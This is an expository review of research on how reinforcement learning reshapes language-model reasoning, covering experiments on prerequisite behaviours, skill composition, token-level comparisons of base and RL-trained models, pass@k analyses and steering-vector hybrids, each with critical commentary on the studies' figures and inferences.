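In the clock experiment, RL could teach the model which method to use for each problem because fine-tuning had already made both methods common. RL promotes a strategy at the rate *s*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *A*), which is zero when the model never uses the strategy, however well it would work. Several teams tested how much a model must already do before RL can build on it. They started with models that rarely use a helpful skill, or that can do the parts of a solution but not combine them, and then added examples of what was missing.

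### Two models, the same training, different results

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same RL training on two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both models on Countdown, the number game from the previous section. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

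Gandhi and colleagues had another language model look for four behaviours in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem requires;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is failing;
- subgoal setting, or aiming for a useful intermediate result;
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target towards the given numbers.

Before RL, Qwen already showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either at any stage. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so counting only explicit verification would have understated how much it was checking.

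Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behaviour before RL. They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions that Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a stronger model, had written to display backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other behaviours, or all four together. With all four, Llama matched Qwen after RL. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% in two control conditions, one where the reasoning in the examples was empty and one where it consisted of placeholder tokens of matching length, so extra length alone was not enough.

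When the examples showed all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined. But backward chaining and subgoal setting each survived when the examples paired them with backtracking alone. Whether RL kept a behaviour seems to have depended partly on what else the model could do, as one would expect if RL were selecting among alternatives.

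In a further condition, every example showed the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama improved as much during RL as it had after correct examples, so the benefit of fine-tuning did not come from showing it how to solve Countdown problems correctly. Once the model was searching and checking, RL could train it to reach right answers. The quality of the reasoning may still matter, because a solution can reject several combinations for good reasons and still end in a wrong answer. The experiment leaves open how sound the steps before the answer need to be.

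The experiment also does not show whether Llama learned to backtrack or only started using an ability it already had. The same doubt applies to Flavell's trained children. In either case, Llama's own RL run had not produced the behaviour.

Because examples from a single game might teach a narrow habit, Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with general mathematical text. From OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, they built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one nearly without them. A language model rewrote both sets into the same question-and-reasoning format. Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other. This is the study's strongest evidence that the behaviours themselves matter, since the two sets matched in format and in the amount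 of mathematics.

### Examples built from a model's own answers

Llama's examples came from a stronger model, or from text that a stronger model had selected and rewritten. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to produce examples without a stronger model. They sampled 64 attempts at each Countdown problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the same model judge whether each attempt was right, and kept only the accurate judgements. They then shuffled right and wrong attempts together with their judgements, joined them with phrases such as "Let me reconsider", and always put a correct attempt last. The resulting text reads as if the model had checked its work and tried again, although it wrote each attempt and judgement separately.

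They fine-tuned the model on these spliced solutions and then ran RL, using only three-number problems at both stages. The table gives percentage accuracy on problems with four to six numbers for several ways of preparing the same model.

| Fine-tuning examples | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| The model's own correct answers | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
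| The model's own attempts, spliced with judgements | 2.8 | 25.1 |

Fine-tuning on spliced solutions barely changed accuracy, but it changed what RL could do afterwards. The model's own correct answers are a useful comparison because the attempts in both sets of examples came from the model itself, but the spliced examples also contained failures, judgements and fresh starts. Accuracy before RL was a poor guide to accuracy after it. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions started four times as high but finished lower.

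Sprague and colleagues say that fine-tuning installs a rough form of the skills and RL then hones them, "improving both how they are used and where". The accuracy figures do not distinguish better execution from better choices about where to use the skills. More direct evidence comes from how well the model judged its own answers. Sprague and colleagues scored its verdicts with F1, which combines how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches. A perfect judge scores 1. On three-number Countdown the model scored 0.96 for recognising correct answers and 0.92 for wrong ones. On four-number problems the scores were 0.65 and 0.97, and on three-digit multiplication, which it had not trained on, they were 0.35 and 0.81.

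When most answers are wrong, a judge can score well on the wrong ones by rejecting nearly everything. If nine answers in ten are wrong, rejecting every answer gives an F1 of 0.95 for the wrong class. The high scores on wrong answers therefore don't necessarily show that checking works broadly, which is how Sprague and colleagues interpret them. The low scores for recognising correct answers suggest that the model transferred the habit of checking to new tasks better than the ability to check well.

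Making the model attempt a problem again when it would otherwise have stopped raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Countdown but lowered it by 1.6 on school word problems and by 2.5 on a word game with scrambled letters. Some of the Countdown gain came from breaking the model out of repetitive loops. The losses show that another attempt can replace a good answer with a worse one, so knowing when to retry is useful in itself.

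### When no complete solution ever appears

Llama and Qwen could both solve some Countdown problems before anyone added behaviours to them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examines the harder case in which a model can perform every step of a solution but never produces a complete one, and proposes two measurements to take before RL begins.

*Full-solution support* is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest practical *k*. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model executes each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. Qu measures it by the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can block the solution.

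The two measurements give three regimes. When both are high, the task is in the *amplification* regime, where RL makes successful solutions more frequent, so pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at large *k*. When the model can perform the steps but rarely produces a complete solution, the task is *composition-limited*, and the model may need worked examples that combine the steps or an easier starting point. When both are low, the task is *acquisition-limited*, and the model probably needs supervised training on the missing steps. High support with low coverage suggests a measurement error, for instance because the model solves the problem by a different route from the one the tester assumed.

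Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each problem used two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models in several ways, then trained each version with the same RL, using 150 updates and three random seeds. The reward required every intermediate string to be correct, which excluded lucky guesses. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

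| Fine-tuned on | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

After being trained on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation perfectly on its own. None solved any test problem in 64 attempts, and both Qwen models still solved none after RL. A hundred examples that combined the operations were enough to change that. RL therefore did not help until the model sometimes combined the operations.

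Gemma looks like an exception. Qu examined its training logs and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, if it solved each of the six only once. At that rate, a test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each would more often than not record no successes. A zero on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce a solution, and RL can sometimes start from successes too rare for the test to find. Qu found this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested separately.

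The last row does not fit well with the idea of primitive coverage. These models had met G only in combinations, and they almost always failed when Qu asked for G alone. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL built on those. Testing G alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the models lacked the skill. Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

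### Does RL learn to combine skills?

Qu adapted the task from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reached a more optimistic conclusion. Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes vowels and another reverses the string. The model first wrote solutions with the definitions in view. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each name meant. Next they trained it with RL, keeping the definitions hidden and rewarding only the final string. They kept some functions out of the RL problems and tested the model on combinations of those.

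RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on anything deeper. RL on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained at those depths. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs did far worse, reaching 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on triples. RL on the string task also helped with Countdown, where a model that had learned the basic operations solved 17% of three-number problems before this RL and 35% after it.

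RL on pairs also changed the kinds of error the model made. Before it, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether, typically by applying one function and stopping. Afterwards none did, and most remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function. Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill. It could also be called a change of choice, since the model now goes on to the next function where it used to stop. Which description is right depends on whether the original model could handle the nesting when it attempted a full solution.

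To show that the original model could not solve these problems, Yuan and colleagues compared its success with the RL-trained model's over many attempts. On problems with five nested functions, the RL-trained model's advantage grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024 attempts. In the studies behind the view that RL only uncovers existing abilities, the gap usually shrinks with more attempts. The growing gap rules out the explanation that the original model knew the answer and needed only a few more tries. But the gap can still close after more than 1,024 attempts if the original model's solutions are extremely rare, so the result shows only that they are rare.

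*OMEGA* (2025) reported that RL on two separate mathematical skills often took a model above 69% on each, but in almost all cases it still could not solve problems that needed both. None of the training problems required both skills, as in the run on single functions, and Yuan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for such failures. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills did not reliably help with composed tasks, while training on composed tasks did help with the separate skills.

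That explanation does not account for the clock experiment, in which Krishnamurthy and colleagues did run RL on composed problems. Their model still gained nothing unless fine-tuning had included a few two-part chains.

### Skills and the connections between them

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, distinguish *skills*, which are local operations such as adding two numbers, from *routing mechanisms*, which determine which earlier results a step uses. In their string problems, one routing mechanism passes only the output of step one to step three, while another passes the outputs of steps one and two together. A model can have every skill and still lack the connection that a problem calls for. (Routing in the clock experiment meant something else, the matching of a whole problem to a method.)

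Kong and colleagues set out two conditions under which RL makes a useful step more common. The model must already take the step in some of its attempts, and attempts that include it must succeed more often than attempts that omit it. If the step occurs in a fraction *p* of attempts, and including it raises the chance of success by Δ, then its share among successful attempts exceeds *p* by

*p*(1 − *p*)Δ / *A*

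where *A* is the overall success rate. For two alternatives, *p*(1 − *p*)Δ is the same push as *s*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *A*).

They also prove that, under the further assumptions of their model, the pieces of a new combination fit together if training included a compatible example of each local connection the combination uses, even if it never covered the whole combination. If any connection lacks such an example, the guarantee no longer holds, though a model might still succeed.

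Their experiments used the string functions of Yuan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on chains of three functions, then ran 300 steps of RL on either single functions or chains of three, and tested the resulting models on unseen chains of four. Accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single functions and 42.6% after RL on chains. In another test, they removed a third of the functions from the RL problems. Restoring those functions as single-function problems did little for accuracy on deeper chains, but restoring them inside chains recovered much of the lost accuracy. Removing and restoring a routing mechanism gave a similar pattern.

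These conditions may explain why Yuan and Krishnamurthy disagree. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, the shortest combination, and their model could already solve some of them. During training they dropped any problem on which all 16 attempts failed or all succeeded, so the model learned only from problems it could sometimes solve. Nested functions are also ordinary programming notation, which Llama had probably met many times in pretraining. It may already have known how to do the inner function and pass on the result, and needed only to do so reliably. In the clock experiment, RL began with chains of three to five parts. Without two-part examples, which showed directly how to join the parts, a model may never have joined them correctly.

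The answer format may matter as well, since about 9% of random guesses earn the reward on clock problems. If a model joins the parts properly in one attempt in a thousand, succeeds in 90% of those attempts, and guesses the rest of the time, only about 1% of its rewarded answers would come from the proper method. If a guess succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, as might happen when the answer is a string, the proper method would produce about 47% of the rewarded answers.

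This reconciliation is plausible but untested, since Kong and colleagues did not study clock problems. A direct test would measure how often the clock model solves two-part chains without having seen examples, then start RL on two-part chains instead of longer ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) offers indirect support. On chains of four string functions, RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first trained on worked combinations started at about 40% and reached about 50% with half as much training data.

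Recombination may have limits even with a reachable starting point. *OMEGA* also included problems that call for a qualitatively different strategy, and accuracy on them stayed near zero after RL in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in programming. After RL on writing simulations of bouncing objects, a model could combine simulation skills it had learned separately, which the study attributes to how readily pieces of code fit together. But its performance stayed near zero on unusual motions, such as perfectly periodic ones, that called for a new kind of solution.

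Abdulsalam and colleagues found that RL produced more novelty in a task where they could check every step. They pretrained a model on simple symbol-rewriting rules and then rewarded only correct final answers. RL first made the model apply the individual rules more reliably. Later, the model began merging several rewrites into one valid shortcut and reusing it. In a separate task, simplifying logic circuits, RL also enabled Qwen3-4B to find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had organised the simple rules into procedures that RL could compress.

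## Token-by-token comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far used puzzles with a short list of possible strategies. Nobody has such a list for contest mathematics, so several teams have compared models token by token. They give a base model and its RL-trained version the same text and record where the two would write different next tokens.

### Where the two models disagree

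*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of base and RL models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model wrote each solution by greedy decoding, and the researchers checked which token the RL model ranked first at every position, given the same preceding text. They call a position "reranked" if the RL model's top token differs from the base model's choice but is among the base model's five most probable tokens, and "shifted" if it is outside those five.

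| Base model and RL method | Reranked | Shifted | Mean rank of the RL model's token | Entropy, relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

DeepSeek-AI used GRPO, which scores each answer against its group. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to estimate how much better than expected an answer is. The mean rank is the average position of the RL model's token in the base model's ordering. Where the models disagree, this rank is at least 2, and the RL model usually chose the base model's second-ranked token.

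Akgül and colleagues write that they found no shifted positions in any pair, but their table lists them at 0.01 to 0.12% of tokens, or about one token in 830 for the PPO pair. These positions make up 1 to 3% of all disagreements. The discrepancy is small, but it matters to a claim that RL never introduces a token the base model had not been considering.

From these figures, Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL teaches "sparse policy selection" rather than new capabilities. However, a solution can consist of plausible tokens and still be one that the base model would practically never write. A 1,000-token solution with 2% of its positions reranked has 20 changed tokens. If the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.3, it will make all 20 choices about once in 29 billion attempts. The base model may still reach the right answer another way, but the ranks of individual tokens are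 weak evidence of whether it could realistically have produced the whole solution.

### Why the changes fall where the model is undecided

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all possible tokens. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has the rest, the entropy is 0.06, while an even split between two tokens gives 0.69.

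Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which often open a new line of thought. Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest average entropy. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks".

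They then ran RL while updating the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this did about as well as ordinary RL on all tokens. The 14-billion model scored about 5 points higher than with ordinary RL on both the 2024 and 2025 contests, and the 32-billion model scored 8 and 11 points higher, respectively. Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. The result is good evidence about which tokens carry a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that only the model's behaviour at forks changed. One network produces every token, so an update made at a fork also alters the probabilities elsewhere.

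Later measurements also show that RL changes a model's predictions most where the next token was most uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how far RL moved its log-probability. The 5% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total change.

Much of this pattern would appear even if RL did not target forks. If the base model's top two tokens have probabilities of 45% and 40%, raising the runner-up's internal score by 0.12 relative to the leader is enough to swap them, but if they have 99% and 1%, it takes 4.6. The same increase applied everywhere would therefore change the preferred token mainly where the model was already undecided. The strength of the relationship also depends on how researchers define a change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and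 colleagues (2026) used entropy alone to identify the tenth of positions with the largest overall change in probabilities, and it scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For identifying the sampled tokens whose probability RL had cut most, the best single measure of the base model's confidence scored 0.63.

RL can also change confident predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. In a 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO left more than 83% of positions almost unchanged, but it changed many positions where the base model had been confident. At about 5% of the strongly changed positions, the RL model's first choice had a base probability below 0.01. SimpleRL, a more constrained GRPO run, left 98% of positions almost unchanged and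 hardly ever promoted such unlikely tokens. DAPO produced the much stronger model, and Meng and colleagues suggest that its rare promotions of unlikely tokens may contribute to its improvement. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than either RL run, so further training does not always produce sparse changes.

### Swapping tokens during generation

Disagreement alone doesn't show that the changed tokens cause the higher score. To test whether they do, Akgül and colleagues had the base model write solutions by greedy decoding, but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed. The resulting solutions matched the RL model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs, and the researchers concluded that a few token choices account for the whole gain.

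The procedure guarantees the exact match. At each position, either the base model chooses the same token as the RL model, or the researchers replace its choice with the RL model's token. The text so far therefore always matches the RL model's own greedy solution, and so does the finished text. This would happen with any two models that share a vocabulary, however different their abilities, so the match is not evidence that the two models are similar. The experiment does show how few corrections were needed.

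The control replaced the base model's token with a random one from its 20 most probable, and accuracy did not improve and often fell. This rules out the possibility that just any change at these positions would help. The control is lenient, though, because the tenth or fifteenth most likely token will often spoil a sentence.

Another experiment used an *entropy gate*, which inserts the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2, whether or not the two models disagree. The gate could have failed, because it misses disagreements where the base model is confident. It matched the RL model exactly on one pair, came close on another and gave large but incomplete gains on the other two, while acting on 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens. The base model's uncertainty can therefore locate many of the useful corrections. But every inserted token came from the RL model, so the test doesn't show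 whether the base model could have made the right choice at those places.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the circularity by letting the base model sample. Their procedure inserts the RL model's preferred token where the two models' first choices differ. Everywhere else it samples from the base model's probabilities, so the text no longer has to match the RL model's. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base was correct in 10.0% of its attempts, its RL-trained version in 19.3%, and the mixture in 18.4%. The mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77 to 109%, while taking about 4% of its tokens from the RL model. Zhang and colleagues' title refers to "a few decisions", but 4% of these long responses is about 250 tokens per response. The hybrid model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also intervenes only where two models disagree.

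The RL model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the full gain. Part of this increase may have little to do with reasoning, because in 43% of responses "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the conversation template rather than answering the question.

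The later swaps added another 5.2 points. In a further control, Zhang and colleagues started with "Alright" and used the base model's first choice at each disagreement. This reached 14.7%, so 1.5 of the 5.2 points came from no longer sampling at those positions and 3.7 came from the RL model's particular tokens. This control is better than random substitution because the base model's first choice is a sensible token.

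Meng and colleagues also ran the swap in reverse, inserting base-model tokens into the RL model's solutions. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 8%, the SimpleRL version 25.5% and the DAPO version 44.8%. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens per solution brought the SimpleRL model down to the base model's level, and inserting about 173 did the same to the DAPO model. In the forward direction, the base model needed about 38 tokens from SimpleRL to match SimpleRL's score and about 280 from DAPO to match DAPO's. Most of the inserted base-model tokens looked reasonable, so a small difference in wording can make the rest of a solution go wrong.

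### Getting the gain without a long RL run

If RL's contribution is a small correction at uncertain points, a much cheaper procedure might produce it. Akgül and colleagues built one, called ReasonMaxxer, which works in four steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to each of 150 problems from the base model, and keep 50 problems on which it got some answers right and some wrong. This leaves 1,000 answers.
2. Mark the tokens where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, usually the top few percent.
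3. Score each answer as GRPO does.
4. At the marked tokens, train the model to make right answers' tokens more likely and wrong answers' tokens less likely. Everywhere else, penalise any departure from the base model.

For an answer with score *A*, the quantity to minimise is

−Σ *A* · log *p*(token), over marked tokens, + 0.2 · (KL divergence from the base model), over the other tokens.

The training adjusts only a small add-on with well under 1% as many parameters as the model itself. Akgül and colleagues compared the resulting model with published RL models on six mathematics tests. The table gives average scores in percent, using the RL model with the best average in each case.

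| Base model | Before training | Best RL model | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer cost about $5, against an estimated $6,300 for the RL model that beat it by 1.3 points. In places, the comparison favours ReasonMaxxer less than the averages suggest. On Qwen3-4B, the RL model scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on a 2023 contest where its base model scored 21.6%, which suggests a problem with the evaluation. Excluding the two contests where the RL model scored below its base model, it leads ReasonMaxxer 59.2% to 57.2%.

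Some of the gain may also come from the model answering in the expected format. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 37.4% of MATH-500 before training and 67.4% after ReasonMaxxer. Liu and colleagues found that the same model, without that training, scored 69.0% on a 500-problem test when prompted with only the question.

Akgül and colleagues describe ReasonMaxxer as free of RL, but it is close to a single round of RL restricted to high-entropy tokens. It rewards the model's own answers with GRPO's formula, but does not sample new answers as the model improves, which is the part of an RL run that takes the most compute. Its success is evidence that RL runs are often longer than necessary for models and tests like these, but does not show what the model learned. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on right answers alone raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2%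 for the full method. About half the gain therefore depended on making tokens from wrong answers less likely, and those tokens could be poor methods or arithmetic slips.

Other methods can match RL too, including one that doesn't target individual tokens. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to a model's weights thousands of times, kept the versions that scored best on training problems, and took a majority vote among their answers. With 50 voters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO for the same amount of training computation. However, voting takes 50 times as much computation as generating a single answer, and Gan and Isola attribute part of the improvement to formatting. Their result makes matching scores weaker evidence that two methods taught a model the same thing.

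### What many attempts reveal

The idea that RL only selects among existing solutions comes in large part from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k for several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once *k*, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

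A model can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had found a valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. The researchers concluded that RL makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, but that distillation can add new ones.

A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts, while the RL model solves one in 90% and the other in 0.1%. On a single attempt, the RL model scores 45% and the base model 5%. After 128 attempts, the base model has almost certainly solved both, while the RL model scores only 56%. The crossing shows that the RL model's range narrowed, but pass@k doesn't show whether the improvement on the first problem came from better choice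 or better execution.

Yue and colleagues also report that the RL model's solutions have low *perplexity* under the base model, meaning that the base model gives their tokens high probability on average. This average can hide a rare but decisive step. For example, one token with a probability of 0.001 under the base model raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the RL model's lead on nested string functions grew with more attempts, so the crossing is not universal. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the RL model lost its lead over the base model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the mixture of the two did better than the RL model. The table gives pass@k in percent on the 120 AIME problems.

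| | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with RL tokens at disagreements | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

Choosing between the two models at random for each attempt gave 61.5% at 256 attempts, so the benefit comes from mixing them within a solution. The RL model's token choices can evidently help a model that keeps more of its variety. The mixture's 6-point lead over the RL model is statistically reliable, but its similar lead over the base model is not quite reliable. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no finite number of attempts can show everything a model can write.

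### Choosing a method or avoiding a slip

In the accuracy formula, a changed token could affect *s* by starting a different strategy, or *a* by preventing an error in the current one. None of these studies sorts the changes this way, though Zhang and colleagues' examples include both kinds.

One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. A solution splits the pairs into two families of 51 and 67 and adds them to get 118. Here the base model's first choice was to open a new section, while the RL model's was "Wait". The text that follows is a check for overlap, which shows that the pair (0, 0) is in both families and gives the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check once "Wait" had started it, so it seems to have had the skill but not used it. In another problem, about a game in which a player may remove one or four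 tokens, the base model was about to write that a player removes 2, and the RL model's choice of 4 corrected the slip.

A check may also fail after it starts. In a geometry problem, a "Wait" led to a valid doubt about whether a rhombus's diagonals must lie along the axes, but the solution kept that assumption and reached a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 swaps from 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Pause and opening words, together with the prefix "Re", made up 2.6%, and numbers another 2.2%. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. A swap's effect on the reasoning is hard to judge from its category, because a change of wording might begin a new method and a changed number might result from a method chosen earlier.

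Meng and colleagues limited the number of swaps and then let the base model finish alone. Accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more swaps. If RL mainly taught the model to pick the right method at the outset, the first few swaps should have brought most of the gain. The steady rise suggests that many swaps along the way were useful. These could be repeated choices, such as when to check, or small corrections.

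Zhang and colleagues tested whether the number of pauses alone explains the benefit. They made the base model write "Wait" whenever the word was among its five most likely next tokens. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. So the RL model's pauses help because of where they fall or because of what the model does after them, but this experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose a more precise experiment that would keep only the RL model's reflective words, at the positions it chooses, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts the same words equally often.

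## Experiments that switch on reasoning behaviours inside a base model

Inserting an RL model's tokens into a base model's answer can show that a few changes are enough, but the inserted words still come from the RL model. A base model that wrote every word itself, after a push towards the right kind of step, would be better evidence of an existing skill. Constantin Venhoff, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, released in October 2025 and heavily revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They built a *hybrid model*, in which the base model writes the text while signals from a thinking model determine when to push it and in which direction.

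The hybrid is meant to combine the thinking model's *s* with the base model's *a* in the accuracy formula. If it scores nearly as well as the thinking model, better choice accounts for most of what training added, provided that the thinking model contributes only choice to the hybrid.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning step

Venhoff and colleagues first used the internal activity of thinking models to identify the kinds of reasoning step these models take. When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the later layers use. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each activation has 1,536 numbers. The researchers had thinking models answer 12,102 exam questions on many subjects, split the reasoning into 430,122 sentences, and averaged the activations within each sentence.

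They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few reusable parts. For a sentence with average activation *x*, it computes

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_enc)), and then *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The first step scores the sentence on every part and sets all but the three highest scores to zero. The second step adds up the remaining parts, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the *W* and *b* terms to make *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Researchers usually give such a network more parts than the activation has entries. Venhoff and colleagues allowed at most 50 and settled on 5 to 15, depending on the model, so each part had to represent many sentences and could act as a category. Another language model then read sample sentences from each category and wrote a title and description for it.

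For the smallest RL-trained model, the categories include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Stating Known Equations" and "Answer Declarations", but also "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which is closer to a subject than to a way of reasoning. A person labelled the 15 categories of a larger model without seeing the titles a language model had given them. Eight of the labels matched fully and six partly. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the content of the sentences, while the language model tended to describe their function.

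The categories were also similar when the researchers retrained the network with different random seeds. On average, 93% of the categories in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. This test may be easy to pass, because the researchers found that directions within a single network often had similarities near 1. If the categories all point in nearly the same direction, most will have a close match in any other run. Venhoff and colleagues expect that other ways of grouping sentences would work equally well, so this similarity between directions affects the meaning of the labels more than the hybrid's scores.

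### A steering vector for each category

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activation to bring out a behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the same team used such vectors to make thinking models backtrack or express uncertainty more or less often. The hybrid steers a base model instead.

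To train the vectors, Venhoff and colleagues had the thinking model write solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them competition mathematics. They ran the base model over each solution and marked the positions where its most likely next token differed from the one the thinking model had written. At each marked position, the sparse autoencoder read the thinking model's activation and assigned a category. The researchers then trained one vector per category to make the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's token, leaving the base model's own weights unchanged. They also trained a small network to set the strength of the push. At a position where the base model's activation is *h* and the category is *c*, the hybrid adds

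α(*h*, *c*) · *V*_*c*

where *V*_*c* is the category's vector and α is a strength that can't be negative.

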